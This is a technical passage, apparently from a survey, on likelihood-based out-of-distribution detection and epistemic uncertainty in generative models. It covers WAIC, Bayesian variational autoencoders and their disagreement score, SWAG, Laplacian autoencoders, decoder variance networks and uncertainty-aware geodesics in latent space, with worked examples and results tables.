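The question remains open. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found the same dependence on complexity in diffusion models, a newer family that generates images by removing noise step by step. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists the failure as a limit of likelihood-based scores and suggests that reducing a model to one or a few numbers discards useful information. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each input before computing its likelihood, more strongly the less it resembles a stored bank of familiar images. This puts the likelihoods in the expected order. The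 order stays right even if the flow receives only noise, which suggests that the detection comes mostly from the comparison with the bank and very little from the density.

### Which failures more models could reveal

With unlimited training images and a network able to represent the true distribution, no epistemic uncertainty would remain. All the models in an ensemble would agree, the variance in WAIC would be zero, and the score would equal the log-likelihood. If Zhang and colleagues are right that the true distribution gives house numbers no density, a plain likelihood threshold would then work. If the true distribution does contain thin regions of high density and negligible probability, the threshold would still fail, and so would WAIC. Problems of typicality, low dimension and the choice of coordinates belong to this second case. A likelihood ratio or an estimate of dimension can address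 them, but a better posterior over the weights can't.

With finite data, an ensemble can expose errors that differ from one training run to the next, which is the case WAIC was designed for. Errors that come from the network's design recur in every member, as in the two-moons example. The constant-volume formula, whose sign is the same for all weights, describes one such error, and a preference for local pixel correlations is another. The five averaged Glows and the failed attempts to reproduce WAIC suggest that shared errors account for most of the problem with house numbers. The evidence is inconclusive, because five networks with the same design and dataset but different starting weights explore only a small share of the models that fit the data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues for a distribution over the weights instead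 of a single estimate.

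## Bayesian variational autoencoders for detecting unfamiliar inputs

In *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Erik Daxberger and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato drew many sets of weights from an approximate posterior in a single training run, instead of training a few networks separately. They considered likelihoods too unreliable on unfamiliar images to use directly, so their score omits the average log-likelihood used in WAIC and measures only the disagreement between models.

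### From one decoder to many

An ordinary variational autoencoder has one encoder, with weights φ, and one decoder, with weights θ. The Bayesian version keeps both networks but treats θ as unknown and samples it by stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which needs the gradient of the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is intractable for a variational autoencoder, so Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato used the gradient of the ELBO instead.

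The substitution changes the distribution that the sampler converges to. For each training image, the ELBO lies below the log-likelihood by the error of the encoder, so the samples come from a distribution proportional to

p(θ) · p(data|θ) · exp(−Σ KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x, θ)))

where the sum runs over the training images. Without the last factor this would be the weight posterior. With it, decoders that fit the encoder badly turn up less often than they should. Nobody can compute how much less often, because the KL term contains the true posterior over codes.

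After a warm-up of one epoch (a pass through the training data), the sampler saves the current weights once per epoch. In the shared-encoder variant, all the saved decoders share one encoder, trained in the ordinary way. In the paired-encoder variant, the sampler also draws encoder weights, and each saved decoder keeps the encoder from the same epoch. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato admit that a distribution over encoder weights is conceptually odd, because the encoder is a tool for inference, not part of the model of the data. They use one anyway because a single encoder trained on clothes gives confident but wrong codes for a digit, while several encoders can at least make different mistakes.

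The next step is to estimate the likelihood of a new image x under each saved model. Averaging p(x|z, θ) over codes from the prior would be hopeless, because almost all of them decode to images unlike x. Importance sampling draws K codes from the encoder instead and corrects for that choice with a ratio:

p(x|θ) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(x|zₖ, θ) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ|x, φ)

This average is unbiased, but its logarithm is noisy and tends to be too low, especially when the encoder fits x poorly. Some of the spread between models therefore comes from which codes were sampled.

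### The disagreement score

With M sampled models, the score first turns the likelihoods into weights that add up to 1 and then takes the reciprocal of the sum of their squares:

wₘ = p(x|θₘ) / Σⱼ p(x|θⱼ),  D(x) = 1 / Σ wₘ²

This D is unrelated to the discriminator of a GAN. The formula for D comes from supposing that x is added to the training data. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is proportional to p(x|θ) p(θ|data). The saved models were sampled from the old posterior, where they count equally, so they need the weights wₘ to represent the new one. The new average of any quantity f is Σ wₘ f(θₘ). If the samples are independent and f has variance s², this average has variance s² Σ wₘ², while a plain average of n samples has variance s²/n. The two variances are equal when n = 1/Σ wₘ², which is called the effective sample size. It is close to M if x would hardly change the posterior, and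 close to 1 if x would shift nearly all the weight to a single model. A low D therefore marks the input as unusual.

Suppose three models give an image log-likelihoods of −100, −101 and −105. Relative to the largest, the likelihoods are 1, 0.368 and 0.007, so the weights are 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. The squared weights sum to 0.601, and D is the reciprocal, 1.66. If the models agreed fully, D would be 3. With log-likelihoods of −100, −120 and −140, the second weight is 2 × 10⁻⁹ and D exceeds 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual number format for neural networks, rounds this to exactly 1, so gaps of 20 and 200 nats give the same D. A gap of 20 nats is easy to reach because it is only 0.026 nats per pixel on a 28 × 28 image.

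D depends only on differences between log-likelihoods, so a change of coordinates, which shifts them all equally, affects WAIC but not D. However, three models with log-likelihoods of −5,000 each also give D = 3, so an image to which all three assign the same very low likelihood counts as perfectly familiar. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato note that perfect density models would agree in assigning a foreign input a low likelihood. The score therefore needs models that are imperfect in different ways.

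They also proved a link between D and the KL divergence from the old posterior to the new one, estimated from the samples as −(1/M) Σ log(M wₘ). An input with the highest possible D has the lowest possible divergence, and vice versa. The proof covers only these extremes, and the two measures can rank other inputs in opposite orders. An image with log-likelihoods of −100, −100 and −200 under three sampled models has D = 2 and a divergence of 32.9, whereas one with −100, −110 and −110 has D ≈ 1.0002 and a divergence of 5.6. The second image is more unusual according to D, but the first is more unusual according to the divergence. D reflects whether any other model comes close to the best one, so a single very poor model hardly affects it.

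### Results on clothes, house numbers and latent codes

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato compared the scores on one small convolutional autoencoder design. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST against held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, shared encoder | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| D, paired encoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |
| Likelihood of one model | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
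| Likelihood ratio | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Typicality test | 0.482 | 0.395 | 0.482 |
| WAIC, five separately trained models | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |

In the test of clothes against digits, with the threshold set to give a true-positive rate of 80%, the false-positive rate was 8.2% for D with paired encoders and 70.3% for the likelihood. The house-number test used house numbers as the familiar images, which is the less usual direction. Unlike Nalisnick and colleagues, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found that the likelihood performed poorly in that direction and decently in the other.

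For the last column, the model was trained on eight kinds of clothing and had to detect the other two as unfamiliar. The figures are averages over five choices of which two to leave out. This test is probably closer to practical use than detecting digits among clothes, since a new kind of input often resembles the old kinds. Even the best score ranked almost a third of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order. The paired encoders helped slightly on the very different datasets and hurt slightly here, but differences of 0.01 to 0.02 between single results, without error bars, are weak evidence for either effect.

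The same score can be computed for a latent code z by decoding it into many images and averaging their D. This is useful for programs that search the latent space for new designs, such as molecules, because they can reach regions where the decoder produces nonsense. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato drew 10,000 codes from a Gaussian with variance 10,000 and decoded 32 images from each. The codes had no true labels as familiar or unfamiliar, so they trained five classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, measured their mutual information on the decoded images, and defined the half of the codes with the lowest values as familiar. D recovered this division much better than two other scores, which were the distance of a code from the shell where the prior has most of its probability and the density of the training images' codes at that point.

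The test is weaker than it looks because a standard deviation of 100 puts almost every code, including those labelled familiar, about a hundred times farther from the centre than the prior does. The labels also come from disagreement within an ensemble, so the experiment mainly shows that, in two ensembles trained on the same clothes, the members disagree about the same images.

### More inference methods and two more scores

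Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, repeated the idea with three ways of sampling the decoder weights. Besides Hamiltonian Monte Carlo they used Bayes by Backprop, a form of mean-field variational inference, and SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which had previously been a method for classifiers. SWAG continues ordinary training and fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through:

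θ_SWA = (1/T) Σ θᵢ,  Σ_SWA = (1/(T−1)) Σ (θᵢ − θ_SWA)(θᵢ − θ_SWA)ᵀ

Here θᵢ are the weights after epoch i. The full covariance matrix is too large, so the method approximates it from the last epochs, 40 in this case. The method samples new decoders from the Gaussian.

After 1,000 epochs of training, Glazunov and Zarras drew 200 decoders per autoencoder and evaluated them on 5,120 test images. Each dataset in a pair served once as the familiar one. They also introduced two scores, the entropy of the weights and the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods. The entropy, −Σ wₘ log wₘ, is low when one model dominates, and the standard deviation is high when the models differ. In the example with log-likelihoods of −100, −101 and −105, the entropy is 0.61 nats out of a maximum of 1.10, and the standard deviation is 2.65 nats.

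| Familiar, foreign | Weights from | Average likelihood | WAIC | Typicality | D | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 0.404 | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.996 |
| | Hamiltonian | 0.404 | 0.558 | 0.410 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| | SWAG | 0.251 | 0.199 | 0.564 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.199 |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
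| | Hamiltonian | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| | SWAG | 0.968 | 0.804 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Bayes by Backprop | 0.597 | 0.612 | 0.637 | 0.812 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| | Hamiltonian | 0.604 | 0.624 | 0.644 | 0.804 | 0.846 | 0.925 |
| | SWAG | 0.603 | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.713 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Bayes by Backprop | 0.587 | 0.645 | 0.446 | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
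| | Hamiltonian | 0.571 | 0.622 | 0.434 | 0.853 | 0.879 | 0.947 |
| | SWAG | 0.590 | 0.628 | 0.443 | 0.776 | 0.800 | 0.593 |

The standard deviation has the best results with Bayes by Backprop and Hamiltonian weights and some of the worst with SWAG, probably because it is sensitive to the poorest decoders in the sample. It is 57.7 for the log-likelihoods −100, −100 and −200, but only 5.8 for −100, −110 and −110. SWAG draws weights from a rough Gaussian around the trained ones, which can produce many poor decoders. D and the entropy mostly ignore these, so their results drop much less. The entropy's small but consistent lead over D may be partly due to rounding, because computers preserve tiny differences near 0 and lose them near 1.

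The results may also flatter the new scores, because Glazunov and Zarras chose them after seeing how the existing ones performed in these experiments.

SWAG hardly lengthened training, while Bayes by Backprop took up to five times as long as an ordinary autoencoder to reach the same likelihoods. Hamiltonian sampling was somewhat faster than Bayes by Backprop but far slower than SWAG, although Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato had expected it to need little more computation than normal training. Glazunov and Zarras argue that the extra training time is worthwhile for anyone who would otherwise train more than five separate models. Once trained, all three methods need 200 likelihood estimates for every input.

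### Why WAIC fails here

In the table, with Bayes by Backprop weights and digits as the foreign images, the standard deviation separates the datasets almost perfectly. But WAIC, which subtracts the square of that standard deviation from the mean, reaches only 0.595. Glazunov and Zarras explain that the likelihood varies far more from image to image than from model to model. For example, if the average log-likelihoods of clothes range over 200 nats, and the models' standard deviation is 1 nat for clothes and 5 nats for digits, the variance term lowers the digits by only 24 nats relative to the clothes. That is too little to move them below most of the clothes.

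With SWAG, WAIC fails in the opposite way. It has the same AUROC as the standard deviation to four decimal places, 0.1990 on digits against clothes and 0.8037 with the two swapped. The variance is evidently so large that the mean no longer affects how WAIC ranks the images. WAIC works only if the variance is large enough to outweigh the mean and is larger for unfamiliar images, and its formula doesn't guarantee either condition.

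Choi and colleagues got their perfect score with Glow models, and WAIC did much worse with their autoencoders. The five separately trained autoencoders of Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato reached only 0.541 on digits against clothes, so using posterior samples instead of separate training runs does not explain the difference. Newer flows do not reproduce the original result either. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained five flow-matching models on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. On house numbers, WAIC had an AUROC of 0.332 and plain likelihood 0.105, and the variance between models was distributed similarly for familiar and unfamiliar images. With the datasets reversed, WAIC scored 0.745 and plain likelihood 0.980. In five of the six dataset pairs they tested, WAIC moved the AUROC towards 0.5, as adding random noise to the likelihood would.

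### Ignorance or scale

The success of the standard deviation could mean that the sampled models are ignorant about foreign images. It could also mean that foreign images have log-likelihoods that move more for the same amount of ignorance. For a decoder with Gaussian pixel noise the difference is easy to calculate. Each pixel contributes −(x − x̂)²/2σ² to the log-likelihood, where x̂ is the reconstructed brightness and σ² the noise variance. If two models' reconstructions differ by a small amount δ, their log-likelihoods differ by about

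δ · (x − x̂) / σ²

If two decoders differ by 0.02 at some pixel, their log-likelihoods differ by 0.01/σ² when both reconstructions are about 0.5 away from the true brightness, but by only 0.001/σ² when they are about 0.05 away. The spread of the log-likelihood across decoders therefore reflects the product of their disagreement and their reconstruction error. σ² is often a fixed setting, and reducing it increases every spread and pushes D towards 1 for all images.

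*Bayesian Autoencoders* (Yong, Pearce and Brintrup, 2021) reports experiments with clothes as the familiar images and digits as the unfamiliar ones. The variance of the log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.982 for a single variational autoencoder with fixed weights. That variance comes entirely from drawing different codes, so it can't measure uncertainty about the weights. The variance of the reconstructed image, which doesn't include the reconstruction error as a factor, reached only 0.610 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.736 with Bayes by Backprop, but 0.990 with five separately trained autoencoders. On this pair of datasets, the reconstructions of separately trained models differ more for digits than for clothes, while much of the other methods' success comes from the reconstruction error.

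The SWAG results also suggest an effect of scale. Clothes had a larger spread than digits whether the autoencoder had learned clothes or digits. Glazunov and Zarras observed that the likelihoods of clothes vary at least twice as much as those of digits.

House numbers are harder to detect as unfamiliar, and the studies' results conflict. *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (Raya, 2020) independently rebuilt the paired-encoder model and used its last ten samples. The figures below are AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

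| Study and models | Average likelihood | D | Spread of the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glazunov and Zarras, 200 decoders, Hamiltonian | 0.604 | 0.804 | 0.925 |
| Raya, ten samples, Hamiltonian | 0.107 | 0.343 | 0.286 |
| Yong and colleagues, five autoencoders, Bernoulli decoder | 0.603 | – | 0.086 |
| Yong and colleagues, five autoencoders, Gaussian decoder | 0.039 | – | 0.065 |

Yong and colleagues found that their networks had learned to copy their inputs. The reconstructions of house numbers looked like the originals, so both the error factor and the spread were small. They used 100 latent dimensions and 20 training epochs, while Glazunov and Zarras used 70 dimensions and 1,000 epochs, but nobody has shown which difference matters. The average likelihoods in the first and third rows are almost identical, so they can't explain why the spread is larger for house numbers in one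 case and smaller in the other. A user therefore can't yet assume that a newly trained autoencoder will produce a larger spread for house numbers.

For telling digits from clothes, changing the decoder is much simpler than sampling the weights and works about as well. Yong and colleagues traced the poor likelihoods to the Bernoulli decoder, which treats every pixel as a probability of being white. A grey pixel of 0.5 contributes at most −0.69 nats even if the reconstruction is perfect, while a black pixel can contribute 0. This favours digits, and the log-likelihood correlated at 0.81 with the share of black pixels, close to what Ren and colleagues found for PixelCNN++. Switching to a Gaussian decoder raised the AUROC of a plain autoencoder from 0.230 to 0.978, above the 0.921 of D. Raya saw the same improvement in a variational autoencoder, from 0.599 to 0.992. *Robust Outlier Detection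 by De-Biasing VAE Likelihoods* (2022) likewise concludes that lightweight corrections are enough for robust outlier detection with these models.

Raya wanted to detect tumours by training on healthy tissue. On two sets of 32 × 32 patches from microscope slides, D had AUROCs of 0.422 and 0.458 and the standard deviation had 0.360 and 0.399, all worse than chance. An ensemble of ten separately trained autoencoders did no better on tumours, although it separated tissue from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.852. A detector that used several statistics of a single autoencoder, such as its reconstruction error and the KL term, reached 0.843 on one of the tumour sets. It reached only 0.394 on the other, but a patch in that set counted as tumour if it contained even one tumour pixel.

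### Larger images and newer models

D is particularly prone to saturating on larger images. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a difference of 0.0001 nats per value between two models adds up to about 20 nats, and D is 1 for both familiar and unfamiliar photographs. The standard deviation does not saturate, but sampling takes more compute as the network grows. *VIKING* (2025) uses variational inference with random projections. It drew 32 decoders for an autoencoder with 6.5 million weights and used the same samples for reconstructions and uncertainties.

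Bayesian treatments of large image generators cover far fewer weights. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation only to the last layer, which contains fewer than 1% of the parameters. Generated images with high uncertainty had many artefacts, while those with low uncertainty looked like standard examples of their class. This tests the model's own outputs, which is a different problem from detecting unfamiliar photographs. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that researchers often confuse the total variability of the samples with uncertainty about the weights, and tracks only the latter through the generation steps.

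For flow matching, a single model currently does better than an ensemble with WAIC. Bomatter and colleagues ran each image backwards through one flow and tested whether the resulting 3,072 numbers looked like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The test separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.946, but celebrity faces with only 0.671. It also wrongly flags familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds, which the flow does not turn into Gaussian noise.

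*Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) applies the disagreement idea from the Bayesian autoencoder to classifiers. It measures how much sampled classifiers differ in their corrected logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. The new scores matched or beat mutual information in every test. They performed only about as well as the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so isolating the epistemic part did not improve detection.

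Autoencoder research still relies on small images. *ELVAE* (2026) trains an autoencoder to output its own uncertainty estimates, and its experiments use two low-resolution datasets and deliberately compact decoders. Changes of equal average strength to the latent code affected a classifier about equally, whichever of two uncertainty components guided them. However, the two components ranked the images' sensitivity to such changes in opposite orders. This shows that the components behave differently, but it does not prove that either corresponds to a single real source of uncertainty.

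## Decoder uncertainty in the latent space of an autoencoder

The disagreement scores of Bayesian autoencoders give one number per image, or per latent code. A user who interpolates between two images, or measures how alike they are, also needs to know which routes between their codes pass through regions where the decoder is unreliable. Many variational autoencoders seem to provide this already. Their decoder computes a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every pixel, so that

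x = μ(z) + σ(z) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel. But training adjusts σ(z) only near the codes of training images. Elsewhere its values depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

*Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) plots the decoder's standard deviation σ for a two-dimensional toy dataset and finds it high in some regions without data and low in others. *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* (Miani, Warburg and colleagues, 2022) finds that on MNIST digits σ is smallest far from the data, where it should be largest. An informal survey by Arvanitidis and colleagues found that many public implementations fix the variance at 1 everywhere.

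### Variance that grows away from the data

Arvanitidis and colleagues replaced the variance network with a model of the precision, 1/σ², that falls towards zero far from the training codes. For each pixel,

1/σ²(z) = Σₖ wₖ exp(−λₖ ‖z − cₖ‖²) + ζ

The centres cₖ lie among the training codes, the weights wₖ are positive, and ζ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. For a single centre with w = 100, λ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.01, σ is 0.1 at the centre, 0.94 at a distance of 3, and at its ceiling of 10 by a distance of 6. The encoder and the mean were trained first, and the precision was fitted afterwards.

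In a test of the effect, two autoencoders for the digits 0 and 1 had the same mean function but different variance functions. The average log-likelihood of held-out images was −68.25 with the ordinary variance network and −50.34 with the new one. However, the user sets how quickly the variance rises by choosing a constant that scales λ, so the data do not determine the size of the uncertainty in empty regions.

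Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, found that variance networks also err close to the data, where they usually give values that are too small. A single observation cannot determine both a mean and a variance. If a training batch contains no neighbours of a point, that point helps to fit the mean but says almost nothing about the variance. They therefore built batches from neighbouring points, and updated the mean and the variance in turn, never together. They also replaced the single variance with a distribution over variances, which makes the decoder's Gaussian a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution. Finally, they fixed the extrapolation:

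σ²(z) = (1 − ν) σ²_net(z) + ν η

Here ν rises from 0 to 1 with the distance from z to the nearest of a set of reference points, and η is a large variance chosen in advance. These are the log-likelihoods of test images, with standard errors over three trained models:

| Decoder variance | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1914.8 ± 2.2 | 1481.4 ± 3.7 | 1809.4 ± 10.3 | 3606.3 ± 2.8 |
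| All four changes | 2018.4 ± 4.4 | 1567.2 ± 4.8 | 1891.4 ± 20.2 | 3614.4 ± 7.9 |

The gain on house numbers is about the size of its standard error, but the gains on the other three datasets are clear. The changes rely on Euclidean distances between points, and Detlefsen and colleagues warn that these distances are often unreliable in high dimensions.

Both methods represent uncertainty from missing data as pixel noise. At a latent code with no training data nearby, a sample from such a decoder is one mean image with independent noise added to each pixel. The weights must vary for samples to show the different images that other, equally plausible decoders would have produced there.

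### A Gaussian over the weights

The Laplacian autoencoder of Miani and colleagues is an ordinary autoencoder with a Gaussian distribution over the weights of both encoder and decoder. Sampling networks from this distribution gives a spread of codes and reconstructions for each image. The obvious way to get the Gaussian is to apply the Laplace approximation to a trained autoencoder. When Miani and colleagues tried this, uncertainty grew away from the data, as it should, but the sampled networks reconstructed images badly.

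They therefore made the Gaussian part of the training. At each step the algorithm samples a network from the current Gaussian, moves the centre along that network's gradient, and updates the curvature matrix H:

H ← (1 − α)H + AᵀA

A is the matrix of derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to the weights, and AᵀA is the curvature of the squared error for a network linearized in its weights. The forgetting factor α stops H from growing indefinitely as training revisits the same images. If AᵀA stays near a constant g for some weight, H settles at g/α and the weight's variance settles at α/g. The width of the distribution therefore depends on α as well as on the data, whereas a standard Laplace approximation sums the curvature over the whole dataset.

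Since the full H is too large to store, Miani and colleagues kept only its diagonal, which treats the weights as independent. Computing the exact diagonal still takes memory that grows with the square of the number of pixels, and an 11-gigabyte graphics card ran out at colour images of about 36 × 36. They therefore also ignored correlations between the features within a layer, so that memory grows only linearly with the number of pixels.

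Approximating the diagonal did little harm, but updating the Gaussian during training instead of computing it afterward mattered a great deal. With an exact diagonal computed after training, the average of the sampled reconstructions had a squared error of 27.1, but the negative log-likelihood, which is high when individual networks reconstruct badly, was 283.3. Updating the Gaussian during training reduced these figures to 25.7 and 25.8 with the exact diagonal, and to 25.8 and 25.9 with the approximate one.

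For out-of-distribution detection, the models were trained on images of clothes and tested on digits. The autoencoder with the Gaussian updated during training beat the other models on both likelihood and typicality, and its variances in the latent space and in the output also separated the two sets. Monte Carlo dropout separated them too, but wrongly gave clothes the higher variance. Yong and colleagues found that a plain autoencoder with a Gaussian decoder already handles this pair well, so these results are weak evidence for detection in general.

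The test on missing data is more informative. Miani and colleagues replaced the upper half of each MNIST digit with noise, then repeatedly encoded and decoded the image while holding the lower half fixed. The lower half of a 5 could also belong to a 3, and different sampled networks completed it as different digits. A classifier then averaged its predictions over the completions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

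| Source of the completed digits | Squared error | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, classifier sees the half image | – | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Variational autoencoder | 104.73 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 106.05 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Five separate autoencoders | 96.23 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Laplacian, Gaussian fitted after training | 101.62 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Laplacian, Gaussian updated in training | 99.59 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

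The completions improved the classifier's calibration but not its accuracy. Five separate autoencoders matched the Laplacian autoencoder on both calibration and accuracy and reconstructed better, so the Laplacian autoencoder's advantage is needing one network instead of five. The variational autoencoder was a weak baseline because its KL term had a thousandth of the usual weight. The calibration figures apply to the classifier's confidence, not to whether the true pixels fall inside the stated intervals.

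A Gaussian around one solution can't represent other solutions with a different shape, and the curvature may be a poor guide even near that solution. In tests on image classifiers, *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) replaced H with the identity matrix, which discards the curvature. Detection improved and calibration stayed similar, but the gap in detection closed when training favoured smoother regions of the loss. This fits the finding of Miani and colleagues that the Gaussian must sit at a point where the curvature is informative. They also report larger gains for networks with more weights than they need. *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) applied a diagonal approximation that scales linearly to image segmentation, where pixel variance detected unfamiliar images better than mutual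 information did.

### Shortest paths and holes in the data

Straight-line distances between latent codes are arbitrary, because two equally good autoencoders can place the same pair of images close together or far apart. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) illustrates this by rotating each code about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The rotation leaves the Gaussian prior unchanged, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same density.

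The usual remedy is to measure distance along the decoded images. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder with respect to the code, a small step dz changes the image by √(dzᵀ M dz), where M = JᵀJ is called the pullback metric. The length of a path is the sum of these changes along it, and the distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic.

Without uncertainty, this fails wherever the data have a hole. A smooth decoder fills the hole with a nearly flat surface, and the shortest path cuts straight across it. Hauberg placed data on a circle, embedded it in 1,000 dimensions and fitted a smooth neural decoder with two latent dimensions. The shortest paths should have been arcs of the circle, but they were almost straight lines. With a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, he could use the average metric instead:

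E[M] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + cov(J)

The covariance term lengthens every step through an uncertain region, and the shortest paths became approximate arcs. Hauberg writes that uncertainty "plays the same role as topology". For opposite points on a circle of radius 1, the route along the arc has length 3.14 and the route through the middle has length 2. If the metric's first term is 1 across the hole and uncertainty adds 3, every step there counts √4 = 2 times as much, so the route through the middle has length 4 and the arc is shorter.

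For a variational autoencoder with a variance network, Arvanitidis and colleagues derived the corresponding average metric, M = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ, where J_μ and J_σ are the derivatives of μ and σ. The second term depends on the slope of σ, not its size, so it vanishes far from the data, where σ levels off at its ceiling, and distances become short again. The steep rise in σ at the edge of the data, which Arvanitidis and colleagues describe as a wall, keeps paths near the data. A random walk under this metric rarely crossed the wall, while an ordinary random walk drifted out of the data. A score for whole images could only have rejected the bad outputs after they were generated.

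They also clustered MNIST digits with k-means and compared the clusters with the true labels. Using geodesic instead of straight-line distances raised the F-measure (100% is perfect agreement) from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 78% to 90% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9.

Hauberg objects to the formula because the noise ε is independent at every code, so a surface sampled from this decoder is not smooth and has no proper derivatives. Separately trained decoders avoid the problem, since each one defines a smooth surface. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) instead measures how much the decoder's output distribution changes between neighbouring codes, which also works for outputs that are not Gaussian. It still relies on an added rule that makes the variance large outside the data.

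### Several decoders with one encoder

Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, trained one encoder with several decoders that had different random initializations. Each batch updated the encoder and one randomly chosen decoder. The decoders generally disagreed more at points farther from the latent codes of the training data, although no rule enforced this.

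To find a shortest path, they minimized its energy, the integral of the squared speed of the decoded path. The path with the least energy is also the shortest, and it has constant speed, which makes the optimization better behaved. With a path cut into T steps at codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T, and an average over decoders f_θ, the expected energy is

Energy ≈ Σₜ E_θ ‖f_θ(zₜ₊₁) − f_θ(zₜ)‖²

Paths that minimized this did not follow the data as closely as Syrota and colleagues had hoped. They suspected that the ensemble understated its uncertainty because all decoders had trained on the same data. They therefore drew the decoders for the two ends of each step independently:

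Energy ≈ Σₜ E_θ,θ′ ‖f_θ(zₜ₊₁) − f_θ′(zₜ)‖² = Σₜ ( ‖mₜ₊₁ − mₜ‖² + vₜ₊₁ + vₜ )

Here mₜ is the decoders' average output at zₜ and vₜ is the variance of their outputs there, summed over pixels. Suppose two decoders output 0 and 2 at one code and 1 and 3 at the next. Each decoder's output changes by 1, so the first formula gives 1. The four possible pairings give differences of 1, −1, 3 and 1, so the second gives (1 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3. Disagreement that stays constant along the path doesn't affect the first formula but adds to the second at every step.

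The change makes the weight of uncertainty depend on how finely the user divides the path. For a path of decoded length L divided into T steps, the movement part of the sum shrinks as L²/T, while the variance part grows in proportion to T. With L = 1 and a variance of 0.01 everywhere, the movement part is 0.1 and the variance part is 0.2 for ten steps. For a hundred steps, they are 0.01 and 2.

Syrota and colleagues trained each model 30 times from different random starts and computed the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images every time. For each pair they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. They compared the ensemble with the variance model of Arvanitidis and colleagues:

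| Dataset | Latent dimensions | Paired t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | 2 | −16.8 |
| MNIST, all digits | 2 | −16.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | −15.3 |
| MNIST, all digits | 50 | −6.5 |

Negative values mean that the ensemble's distances varied less. The reported p-values are close to 1 because the null hypothesis was that the ensemble varied less, so the test could only provide evidence against this. The large t-statistics are evidence that the ensemble did vary less, although they somewhat overstate the certainty because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models.

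*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) explains why geodesic distances should be stable across retrained models. If two models have the same data distribution and their decoders trace out the same surface, their latent spaces are different maps of that surface, and distances along it are the same in both. The proof requires that a decoder never sends two codes to the same output, which ordinary variational autoencoders do not guarantee. Across 30 retrained models with eight decoders each, geodesic distances varied less than straight-line ones on three MNIST digits (t = −8.64), where the model design met this condition. They also varied less on celebrity faces with 64 latent dimensions (t = −22.33), where the design might not have met it. For the faces, however, images along the geodesic looked almost the same as those along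 the straight line.

A distance can be stable without being accurate. Syrota and colleagues point out that a distance equal to 1 between any two different codes would be perfectly stable but useless. Geodesic distances also depend on how the user measures differences between images, and squared pixel differences may not reflect what matters about a face or a protein.

Geodesics are also slow to compute. A straight-line distance takes one subtraction per dimension, but each geodesic needs its own optimization with many decoder evaluations. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) reports that computing geodesics took 4 seconds with the plain latent metric, 30 seconds with the pullback metric and a minute with a metric based on the KL divergence. Its method describes the region occupied by the codes separately, so the decoder's variance no longer has to mark the edge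 of the data.

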